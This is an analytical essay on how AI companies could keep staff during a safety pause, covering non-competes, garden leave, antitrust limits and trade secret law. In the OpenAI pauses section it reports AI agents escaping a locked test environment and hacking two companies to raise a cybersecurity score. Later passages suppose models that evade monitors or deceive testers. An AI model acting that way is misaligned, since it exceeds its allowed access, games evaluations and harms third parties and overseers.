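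The calculations treat all researchers as equal, which they aren't, and leave out the paused company's chips. If that company rented its idle chips to a rival, *m* would rise for any researcher who moved to that rival.

In that example, the public gets most of the intended delay, but the company permanently loses a quarter of its researchers to competitors. The company's managers would therefore see the pause very differently from the public, so a threat to leave can stop a pause that would have worked.

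### Anthropic's promise to plan for a pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. During the pause, Anthropic would work on the missing security measures and keep its existing models available to partners. It also promised to document and test its procedure for pausing. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who wrote as an Anthropic insider, cited the commitment on finances and said staff had discussed what they would do.

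The promise was brief and didn't mention employees. But it dealt with part of the problem, because a company that has set aside enough money to go without a new model can also afford to keep paying its staff.

By version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had shifted its emphasis from money to procedure. Anthropic said it would pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security than Anthropic had. It also said it would "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses" and run exercises to check that it was ready for them. These preparations are close to the early warning that the LessWrong post recommends.

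Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, contains neither promise. It replaced the original pause commitment with narrower ones that depend on competitors. None of the changes Anthropic lists between then and version 3.4, the current policy, restores a commitment to plan for a pause. The company may still have such plans, but it no longer publicly commits to having them.

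Anthropic's current policy commits it to delaying development of a "highly capable" model in two situations. A model counts as highly capable if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. One situation is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Researchers who left for a competitor during the delay could shrink that lead and so help end the commitment.

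The other situation is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good. Staff could still leave, but their departure would do less harm because the companies with comparable models would all have strong safeguards. Since April, Anthropic has also noted in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. This is a statement of intent, so employees can't rely on it when making plans.

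### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has paused training. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. On August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to a separate Axios report, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*.

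A second pause was broader. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed without a live internet connection.

The public accounts of these pauses don't mention a staff revolt or a wave of resignations, which is mildly encouraging evidence that a company can stop important work for a week or two and keep its staff. But changing jobs takes longer than that, and employees had good reason to expect their work to resume, since each pause followed a specific failure that engineers could fix. A pause of six months or more, with no agreed end, would be a much harder test. Even then, we would need to count resignations before, during and after the pause to tell whether people had left because of it.

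Some of the pressure inside these companies now favors a pause. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he didn't want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that people may be unable to control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him but said the company was trying its best. One resignation won't change a company's plans, but if many researchers felt the same way, managers would have to weigh the staff they might lose by pausing against those they might lose by continuing.

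### A pause that several companies join

If all the leading companies paused together, an unhappy researcher at one of them would gain little by moving to another. In the worked example, a joint pause lowers *m*, because the employers that have not paused have fewer chips and weaker models. If *m* fell to 0.25, then even if 388 of the 400 researchers left, they would undo only about a quarter of the pause.

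Many employees seem to want a coordinated slowdown. In July 2026 they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios counted more than 1,200 signatures from people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signers accept that no laboratory can slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure".

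The people who signed the letter are among those whose departure a company would fear, so their support makes a joint pause look more feasible. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave if only their own employer paused. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and someone can sincerely want everyone to stop while refusing to be the only one who does. A manager also can't learn from the letter what the many employees who didn't sign would do. Researchers could promise to stop if enough colleagues at other companies do the same, but that is a different kind of commitment from a petition to the government.

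A joint pause also has to cover the companies that departing staff could join. Startups such as Discovery Loop and Ineffable Intelligence have enough money to train large models, and an agreement among the five biggest companies would make these startups more attractive to restless staff. Foreign companies are another gap. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected a pause, arguing that China wouldn't join one. But few American researchers are likely to move to a Chinese laboratory, so startups are probably the bigger gap for staff departures.

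### Why companies can't just agree not to hire

A no-poach agreement, in which the other companies promise not to hire anyone from a company that has paused, seems like a simpler fix but would probably be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including those that restrain competition for workers. If employers agree not to hire each other's staff and the agreement serves no wider joint project, courts generally treat it as unlawful without considering whether it had benefits.

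In 2010 the Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach one another's employees with job offers. The companies settled by promising to stop. Workers then brought a class action for about 64,000 people, arguing that the agreements had held down their pay. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million offer from Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel as too low, then approved a $415 million settlement in 2015. Together, the class action settlements come to roughly $6,800 per worker before lawyers' fees. Many of the agreements only barred companies from making the first approach, so a complete ban on hiring one another's staff would restrict workers more.

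AI companies could argue that their agreement to restrict hiring was different because it protected the public. Courts weigh the benefits of a hiring restriction when it is a reasonably necessary part of a legitimate collaboration, and a joint safety project might qualify. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that anyone who wants an exception for that reason should ask Congress.

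Each company remains free to decide on its own not to recruit from a paused rival. This arrangement would be fragile, since the first company to resume recruiting could hire the best people. It would also be unfair to some employees. A researcher who thinks her employer is handling a pause dishonestly should be able to leave for a more careful company, but a hiring ban would block her as well as colleagues who simply want to keep building.

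Antitrust law may also limit a joint pause that doesn't mention hiring, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs allege, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, and American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for legislation. A private deal to stop training on the same day would be much riskier.

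A statute avoids most of this, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but would let the government block risky training and would make frontier companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A researcher who disliked the wait would face the same rule at any other company the law covered, and might not change jobs over a delay of two or three months. She could avoid the rule by joining a startup only if the law didn't define that startup as a frontier company.

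## Can a non-compete or garden leave carry a safety obligation?

A non-compete or garden leave can keep a researcher out of a rival company for six months or a year, but neither governs how she works there afterwards, so the safety benefit is mostly the delay. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, doesn't enforce employee non-competes. British courts enforce reasonable ones, and Google DeepMind has relied on them, but the British government promised in October 2026 to restrict them.

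### How courts judge a non-compete

Under British law, a non-compete is unenforceable unless the employer persuades a court that it is reasonable, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

To enforce a non-compete, an employer needs a legitimate interest to protect. English courts have long accepted trade secrets and customer relationships, and sometimes a stable workforce. They don't accept a wish to avoid competition or to stop people from using their general skill and knowledge. The House of Lords made this distinction in *Herbert Morris v Saxelby* (1916), when it refused to enforce a seven-year non-compete against an engineer.

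The clause must also be no broader or longer than the interest requires. An AI company could probably justify keeping someone who trains its largest models away from another developer of large models for a while, but it would struggle to justify keeping her away from a hospital that uses AI to read scans. The typical British clause lasts about six months, and the Department for Business and Trade expects courts to uphold clauses longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances.

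Most American states apply a similar test. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide, says the restriction must last a reasonable time and cover a reasonable geographical area. If a clause is too broad, judges in some states redraw it. English judges may delete words if the rest still makes sense and has much the same overall effect, as the Supreme Court held in *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), but they won't rewrite the clause.

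A clause that a court would not enforce can still stop someone from taking a new job. The Department for Business and Trade worries that workers obey clauses that may be unenforceable because they fear a lawsuit, in which the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs.

### How garden leave differs

Garden leave normally happens during the notice period. Suppose a researcher's contract requires six months' notice. She resigns, and her employer cuts off her access to its systems and sends her home on full salary. She is still an employee, so she still owes the company loyalty and can't start work for a rival. Her job ends when the notice does, and a non-compete may begin then. Many contracts subtract the time spent on garden leave from the non-compete. Without such a term, six months of garden leave followed by a 12-month non-compete would keep her from working for a rival for 18 months.

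The law firm Macfarlanes describes garden leave as, in effect, a paid non-compete. The pay makes it easier to defend because the employee still has an income while she is kept from working elsewhere, but an English court can still refuse to hold someone to an excessive notice period.

The company's safety framework is a workplace rule, so in theory it still applies to an employee throughout her garden leave, but she isn't doing any work for it to govern.

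### California's ban and how far it reaches

California law voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. *Business and Professions Code section 16600* (Public.Law) requires courts to strike down employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored". The ban also covers contracts that the restrained worker never signed, so two companies can't avoid it by agreeing between themselves to restrict where a worker can work.

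Since January 2024, California has also claimed authority over contracts signed elsewhere. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, a void clause is unenforceable wherever and whenever the parties signed it. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue. In the findings in LegiScan's *CA SB699*, the legislature asserts that California's policy overrides other states' laws when someone seeks work in California, even if they signed the contract while living in another state. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software vendor, found both sections still on the legislature's website on October 6, 2026.

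Courts outside California don't have to follow its law on non-competes. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order against Michael Hermalyn, a former executive at the betting company DraftKings who had moved to California to work for a competitor. The order barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the judges didn't think California had a "materially greater interest" than Massachusetts, which has its own detailed non-compete statute.

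A federal court in California has also declined to apply the ban. Smith, Mufson and DiGennaro (2025), in *California's Noncompete Ban Getting Sidestepped in Court Rulings*, describe a remote worker in Nevada who had California clients and access to a California office. The court applied Maryland law, as his contract specified, because it found no real connection to California. A North Carolina court was more receptive to California's law in the case of a man who had traveled to California for work at least 25 times.

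A non-compete won't hold against someone who lives and works in San Francisco. The outcome is less certain for a DeepMind researcher who leaves London for a job there. An English court could order her to comply with her contract, while a California court would almost certainly refuse to. Under the wording of section 16600.5, Google might also risk a lawsuit in its home state if it tried to enforce the clause, though that may depend on which Google company employed her.

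California does protect employers while a fixed-term contract is running. An appeals court upheld an order that stopped Netflix from recruiting Twentieth Century Fox employees who were on such contracts. Seyfarth notes that the court considered the state's policy against non-competes but gave more weight to the "stability and predictability" of fixed-term employment. An AI company could therefore hire its most important researchers for, say, three years and have some protection against poaching during that time, but none afterwards.

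### Florida's law and the failed federal ban

Florida's CHOICE Act, by contrast, lets employers use a non-compete or paid garden leave to restrict staff for up to four years if they earn more than twice the average wage in the relevant county. Under the act, which took effect in July 2025, the employer must tell them in writing that they may consult a lawyer and give them seven days to consider the agreement. If a former employee joins a rival and the employer sues, the court must order her to stop working there. She can have the order lifted only with clear and convincing evidence, for example that she won't do similar work or use confidential information.

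A four-year restriction could end a researcher's career in frontier AI, since ChatGPT has existed for only about that long. But the Florida act covers only people who work mainly in Florida, or whose employer has its main office there and whose contract chooses Florida law, so OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't use it for their San Francisco staff.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, tried to ban non-competes nationally in 2024. Its rule would have banned virtually all new ones but left senior executives' existing ones in force, according to *The FTC's Employee Noncompete Rule is Officially Dead* (2025), by the law firm Cozen O'Connor. A Texas court blocked the rule on August 20, 2024, two weeks before it was to take effect. The Federal Register records that the commission voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals and removed the rule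 from the federal code on February 12, 2026. The courts had found the rule arbitrary and beyond the commission's legal powers, according to Orrick (2026), another law firm.

State law decides whether an American non-compete is valid, although Husch Blackwell notes that the FTC can still challenge unfair ones case by case. A researcher's freedom to change jobs therefore depends mainly on where she lives and what her contract says.

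### Britain's promised reform

In May 2023 British ministers announced a three-month limit on non-competes but never introduced it. The Department for Business and Trade reopened the question in November 2025 with a paper on several options and took responses until February 2026. The Employment Lawyers Association (2026) took the growing importance of AI into account and thought the evidence didn't justify general reform. According to an article on Mondaq, the UK's competition authority thought a time limit alone wouldn't be enough, but it opposed a complete ban because some senior roles may need protection.

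Koopman (2026), in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*, reported that AI founders pushed harder in a September letter from 22 founders and executives, including the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Synthesia. They wanted ministers to ban lengthy restrictions on former employees and curb long notice periods and garden leave. They called labour mobility a "collective action problem" because no company wants to drop its restrictions while competitors keep theirs.

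On October 9, 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-competes, saying they would "no longer be a barrier to hiring for our most promising startups" (quoted in Crossland Solicitors, *Reforming non-compete clauses*, 2026). He gave no details of how the law would work (Crane, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, 2026). The autumn Budget added little beyond a promise of more detail in "early 2027", so the reasonableness test still applies.

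The options in the 2025 paper would have very different effects on a well-paid DeepMind researcher with a 12-month clause.

| Option | Likely effect on her non-compete |
|---|---|
| Three-month limit | At most three months, and only if a court finds that reasonable |
| Limit by company size, such as three months above 250 staff and six below | At most three months at DeepMind; a small startup could hold her for six |
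| Complete ban | Unenforceable, but notice and garden leave would remain |
| Ban below a salary threshold | Probably none, because she earns too much |
| Ban below a threshold, with a three-month limit above it | At most three months |

Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that firms would respond to a ban by making more use of garden leave, though Burnham also promised to tackle lengthy notice periods. The Department for Business and Trade expects some employers might withhold deferred pay from people who join competitors, or share less information inside the company.

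That last response could harm safety, because if fewer employees can see a model's test results, fewer can notice a problem and object. But a freer job market makes it easier for someone who has objected unsuccessfully to work elsewhere. American framework laws mostly don't cover the startups that Burnham wants to help, and Britain has no equivalent law for them.

### DeepMind's non-competes

*Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (TechRepublic, April 2025), drawing on reporting by Business Insider, described how DeepMind used non-competes and garden leave in Britain. The restrictions lasted from six months to a year and applied especially to people on key projects such as Gemini. Some senior researchers faced a full year of paid garden leave. A former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to sign someone who couldn't start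 until then.

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, had made the complaint public a few weeks earlier. He wrote that every week someone from DeepMind contacted him "in despair" to ask how to escape notice periods and non-competes. He called the practice an abuse of power and urged staff not to sign them. De Freitas wasn't a neutral witness, because he worked for a competitor that wanted to hire these people, and he mentioned that they were asking him for jobs. The people who wrote to him were also probably the unhappiest employees.

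Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests". The second half of that reply closely follows the legal test and doesn't mention safety. The public account also doesn't suggest that DeepMind treated moves to careful rivals differently from moves to careless ones.

TechRepublic reported that some London researchers considered moving to California to escape the clauses. The August 2026 figures in Fortune show that the restrictions haven't stopped people from joining rivals, but they don't separate London staff from Californians or show how long anyone waited.

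There is no public sign that Google has shortened the non-competes since. But in November 2026 it agreed to ease, for new hires, a lifelong ban on criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

### What the clauses leave out

Once a non-compete expires, the researcher can train any model in any way her new managers allow. If she joins a company the non-compete doesn't cover, it doesn't affect her work.

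A non-compete also restricts moves based on whether the new employer is a competitor, which has little to do with how careful that employer is. California law let Jan Leike leave OpenAI and join Anthropic in the same month, May 2024. A 12-month clause like those DeepMind uses could have kept him out of a rival laboratory until May 2025, even to do safety research. A startup with no safety framework might be easier to join, if it was too small or too different to count as a competitor.

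Only the former employer can enforce a non-compete or garden leave clause, and it can waive the clause for any reason. It may also enforce the clause most strictly against the people whose departure would embarrass it.

Non-competes do better at leaving people free to give warnings, since they restrict where someone works and not what she may report. Garden leave does slightly worse, because an employee on leave has lost access to the documents that would support a warning and still depends on the company for her salary. Regular pay may also make it easier to speak up than unemployment would, however.

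### Could public safety count as a legitimate interest?

A company might argue that it is protecting the public as well as its profits. It could point out that California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they secure model weights against insiders, and that an accident at a rival could bring stricter rules for the whole industry.

Since the *Nordenfelt* case of 1894, English judges have asked whether a restraint is reasonable for the public as well as for the parties. American courts often weigh the likely injury to the public too. But judges usually treat harm to the public as a reason to refuse enforcement, and they are unlikely to enforce a clause that protects no recognised interest of the employer just because it benefits the public. The researcher could also argue that the public loses if an expert on dangerous models is kept from working for a year.

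If the dangerous knowledge is secret, it probably counts as a trade secret, and the company already has a recognised interest to rely on. Public safety would add something only where the danger comes from the researcher's general skill, and courts have refused for more than a century to let employers restrict the use of that skill. A judge could extend the law to allow it, but that would be a large extension.

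### A clause aimed at unsafe work

A company could draft something narrower than an ordinary non-compete. For 12 months after leaving, a researcher would agree not to train general-purpose models above 10^26 operations at any company that lacks a published safety framework. The clause might include these terms:

- The new employer's framework must set danger thresholds, require testing before release and protect model weights.
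- The old employer pays her full salary for as long as the clause keeps her out of a job that she has been offered.
- An outside reviewer decides whether the new employer qualifies, and the old employer can't waive the clause without the reviewer's consent.
- She may do safety testing anywhere, and may report any danger to a regulator.

Under this clause the researcher could move to Meta or Anthropic the next day. She could also join a billion-dollar startup and test its models, but she couldn't train the largest ones until the startup published a framework. That would give the startup a reason to publish one, because it would otherwise lose a year of her best work. The clause does better than a non-compete on content and on warnings, and it partly fixes the problem of waiver.

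A non-compete that carried a safety obligation would be void in California because it would restrain someone from lawful work, and the statute covers even the narrowest clause. The company would also commit a civil violation by putting it in a contract, so this option is unavailable for most staff at the leading American laboratories.

British law leaves a little more room, but a judge would find it odd that the clause lets the researcher join her old employer's strongest competitors and bars her only from companies without a framework, which are mostly small. That makes sense as a safety measure but very little sense as a way to protect trade secrets, the interest a court would recognise. If the company widened the clause to cover every rival, it would be easier to defend but would no longer have much to do with safety.

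The reviewer's role is also weak, because it could give an opinion but couldn't take the researcher to court. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 often lets an outsider enforce a contract term written for its benefit, but not against an employee. The researcher would have to sign a separate agreement with the reviewer or a public body before it could sue her, and a court might treat that agreement as a restraint of trade as well.

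Even a valid clause might achieve little. A startup could publish a minimal framework, hire her and rewrite it a month later. If the reviewer also had to judge whether the framework was good and whether the startup followed it, they would need access that no contract between the researcher and her old employer could provide. If the largest companies agreed to adopt the same clause, startups could complain under antitrust law that these companies were denying them staff.

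### What a delay is worth

The best argument for non-competes and garden leave is that know-how loses value over time. A researcher who waits a year still has her skill, but some of what she knows about her old employer's methods will be out of date, and others will have discovered some of the rest.

The evaluator METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), found that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. Over a wait of *t* months, task length grows by this factor:

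$$2^{t/3.6}$$

The length of tasks the best models can do would rise roughly threefold in six months (about 1.7 doublings) and roughly tenfold in twelve (about 3.3 doublings). A researcher who resigned when the best models could do three-hour tasks would return twelve months later to models that could do 30-hour ones.

This is only a rough proxy for how fast secrets lose value. METR measures what models can do, mostly on software tasks, and much of the improvement may come from more chips and data, which don't make an old training method less useful. A method that halves the cost of training still halves it when models are ten times better. Faster progress can even make a secret more valuable, because a three-month lead then means a bigger gap in ability.

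Progress in training methods is probably a closer measure. The table compares METR's doubling time with the nine-month halving time for computing needs that Pilz and colleagues cite, and the two give quite different results.

| Wait | Rise in AI task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Fall in computing needed, halving every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
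| 12 months | 10 times | 2.5 times |

On the slower measure, a researcher whose knowledge is nine months ahead of her new colleagues' is worth as much to them as doubling their computing power if she starts immediately. If she spends six months on garden leave while they keep improving, she arrives only three months ahead, which is worth about a quarter more computing power. After nine months of leave, she has no advantage. This calculation ignores that some of her knowledge ages faster than the rest. Her memory of a particular setting may be useless within weeks, while her sense of how very large training runs go wrong could be useful for years.

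DeepMind seems to consider a six-month delay valuable. Fortune's August article cites a 2025 Financial Times report that the company had begun holding back some sensitive papers on generative AI for that long to keep competitors from benefiting.

Garden leave would help most during a conditional pause. In the earlier worked example, 100 researchers who left for rivals cut the effect of a six-month pause from 2,400 researcher-months to as little as 1,500. If all 100 had to spend those six months on garden leave, the pause would have its full effect. At a hypothetical salary of $1 million a year each, this would cost the company $50 million. Garden leave would also make a threat like the one at OpenAI in 2023 less frightening, because nobody could start at Microsoft immediately. But the company would still lose the 100 people permanently, and the garden leave term would have to be in their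 contracts before the pause began. That is realistic in London, but in San Francisco a researcher who wanted to leave could probably resign and start work elsewhere regardless.

Delaying a departing employee's move to a rival offers less protection when what they know is dangerous in itself. A method that makes models better at evading their monitors could lose its commercial value within a year, once rivals have something stronger, but remain just as dangerous to anyone who uses it.

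## Can trade secret law stop dangerous knowledge from moving?

Trade secret law can stop a researcher from taking her employer's files to a new job and, if the employer can prove its case, from using specific secrets she remembers. It doesn't cover her general skill and knowledge, which may be what helps a careless new employer most. The law also protects a secret's owner rather than the public, so a company that owns a dangerous method can usually license or publish it.

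### What the owner has to prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in a US federal court when someone misuses a secret connected to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Almost every state has a similar law. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on recent AI cases by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, lists three elements of the claim: the company has a trade secret, it took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it through improper means.

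Under trade secret law, improper means include theft and breach of a duty of secrecy. A researcher who learned a method honestly at work can still break the law by using it elsewhere without permission. Her new employer is also liable if it uses the method and knows, or has reason to know, where it came from. Anyone who works out the same method independently may use it.

Remembering a trade secret instead of copying it is no defence. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, states that facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets if they meet the usual definition. That definition excludes anything outsiders already know or could easily find out by proper means. The instruction distinguishes memorised facts from the employee's personal skills.

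In AI, it is often hard to separate a trade secret from an employee's general skill. Suppose a company discovers that changing the learning rate (how far each batch of data adjusts a model) at certain points keeps a very large training run stable. The exact schedule could be a trade secret. A researcher's ability to tell from a graph that a run is going wrong is general skill, even if she acquired it by watching that company's runs. Her sense of roughly which schedules tend to work lies between the two, and a court would ask how specific it is and how many people in the field already know it.

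If a trade secret's owner wins, a judge can order the defendant to stop misusing the secret and award damages for the owner's losses and the defendant's gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, the judge can award additional damages of up to twice that amount. *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, the text of the act on govinfo, also allows a court in extraordinary circumstances to have property seized before hearing from the other side, to stop a secret from spreading.

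In exceptional cases where an order to stop using a trade secret would be unfair, Govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* allows a judge to let the defendant keep using it and pay a royalty. This remedy works badly for dangerous knowledge because it compensates the owner but leaves the method in use.

### Inevitable disclosure

Some American courts have gone further and kept people out of jobs because they would inevitably use what they knew. The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, who ran PepsiCo's business in California, accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which sold the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months. It reasoned that he couldn't make decisions about Quaker's drinks without relying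 on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans, and it also counted his lack of candour about the move against him.

This theory, called inevitable disclosure, would fit an AI researcher well. If she knows that her old company tried three training methods and only one worked, she can't forget that when her new colleagues ask which to try. But a court order based on the theory amounts to a non-compete she never agreed to, and it does no more for safety than an ordinary non-compete does.

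California rejects the theory of inevitable disclosure. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a case about a sales executive who moved to a rival lock maker, a state appeals court reasoned that the theory would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete. Beck Reed Riden also points to *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), which held that possessing a secret without using it isn't misappropriation.

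Congress adopted part of California's position. Under the federal act, a judge may not prevent someone from "entering into an employment relationship". The judge may put conditions on the job, but these must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, and "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also can't conflict with a state law that protects the right to practise a lawful profession, so California's ban on non-competes also limits federal claims. An employer elsewhere can still ask for a broader order under state law if its state accepts inevitable disclosure.

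### What one researcher knows

A researcher who leaves an AI company for a startup takes several kinds of knowledge with her, and the law treats them differently.

Model weights are the easiest case for trade secret law because they are extremely valuable, companies guard them closely, and nobody can memorise them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A departing employee would have to copy the weights, and the company would have to show, perhaps from its access logs, that she did so without permission. Protecting weights helps safety because someone who holds them can train away a model's refusals and run it where nobody is monitoring it. But a court order can't retrieve weights that she has already posted online, and a company that publishes its own weights permanently gives up trade secret protection for them.

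A training recipe is the set of choices used to turn data and chips into a particular model, such as the mix of data, the order of the training stages and the design of the rewards. It can be a trade secret even when many of its ingredients are public. The company would have to describe the recipe precisely enough for the startup to respond, then show that the startup used it and didn't discover it independently. Independent discovery may not take long. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI last months rather than years, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The figure doesn't show how the laggards caught up, but it suggests that protecting a recipe mainly delays competitors.

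Whether that time is good for safety depends on the recipe. Trade secret law protects a method that makes models good at evading their monitors in the same way as one that makes them more honest, though it would be better if the first stayed where it was and the second spread quickly.

The results of failed experiments can also qualify as trade secrets. Lawyers call this negative know-how, and under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, it includes expensive research proving that a process won't work. Misuse is hard to prove, however, because the alleged use is something the startup didn't do. If she advises against an experiment, a judge would have to decide whether she was remembering a secret result or exercising good judgement. Taken to its limit, the rule would prevent her from warning her new colleagues that they were repeating a mistake.

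Keeping knowledge of failures secret is mostly harmful for safety. If a reward scheme taught a model to deceive its testers, every laboratory would benefit from knowing before it tried the same thing. Sharing the warning would save rivals money, but it would still be better for the public, because rivals could learn that the scheme is dangerous without learning the rest of the training method.

A test result showing a dangerous capability is harder to classify. Suppose an unreleased model gave testers useful help with making a pathogen. The company could say the result is valuable because rivals could learn from it how far the company's research had got. A critic could reply that the company mainly fears embarrassment, and that avoiding embarrassment isn't the kind of economic value the definition requires. This dispute may not matter much to the researcher, because her confidentiality agreement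 probably covers the result whether or not it is a trade secret.

Keeping secret the exact prompts that drew dangerous help from a model protects the public, but hiding the fact that the model can give such help harms it. Federal law lets a departing employee report some matters in confidence to a government official without trade secret liability, but that immunity wouldn't cover a conversation with her new manager.

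A departing researcher can take her general expertise to a startup. Her old company has no trade secret claim over her skill at planning experiments, fixing unstable training runs or judging other people's ideas. If she is dangerous to the public mainly because she is very good at building powerful models for people who take few precautions, trade secret law can't reduce that danger.

### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

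The AI dispute that best shows the difference between files and memory is the lawsuit Elon Musk's xAI filed in August 2025 against its former engineer Xuechen Li. xAI alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account before taking a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports that xAI also alleged he changed the password to an important account and later confessed in two meetings and a handwritten note.

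On September 2, 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI a temporary restraining order. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days of forensic examination. It also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted.

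This was a severe restriction for a California court to impose on an AI engineer, and the court imposed it without a non-compete. But the court based the work ban on evidence about files, and the ban was to end once they were gone. Another part of the order barred Li from using any of xAI's confidential information, which would include what he remembered. An expert can check a laptop for copied code but has no comparable way to check whether an engineer is relying on his memory.

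OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Li's lawyers said that the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Judge Lin let him invoke his right against self-incrimination question by question. In June 2026 xAI's case against him was still open, and he denied wrongdoing.

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, which had hired several xAI employees that summer. xAI alleged that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code to his own device before joining OpenAI. Judge Lin dismissed the complaint on February 24, 2026, writing that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit*, 2026). She thought xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but it hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI told them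 to take anything or that they used what they took after joining OpenAI. In March she refused to pause the case for six months while xAI looked for evidence (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

An amended complaint came closer to a dispute about remembered knowledge, because it focused on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Judge Lin permanently dismissed the complaint on June 15, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). She held that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that such a request alone didn't imply that OpenAI wanted Li to reveal secrets.

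The order against Li had also weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. Because he never started work there, xAI couldn't argue that he had used its secrets on OpenAI's behalf.

### How would anyone prove use?

Even with stolen files in evidence, it is hard to show that a particular secret helped to produce a particular model. Outsiders can't see the training code, and developers can't fully explain how their models work. Beck Reed Riden suggests looking to circumstantial evidence, as a California court did in *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019). WeRide, a self-driving car company, said that former executives had taken its source code to a competitor. The court granted a preliminary injunction after an expert testified that the competitor couldn't have developed its driving system independently in the ten weeks after one of them left. The competitor had also put its radar in the same unusual place on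 the car's roof as WeRide.

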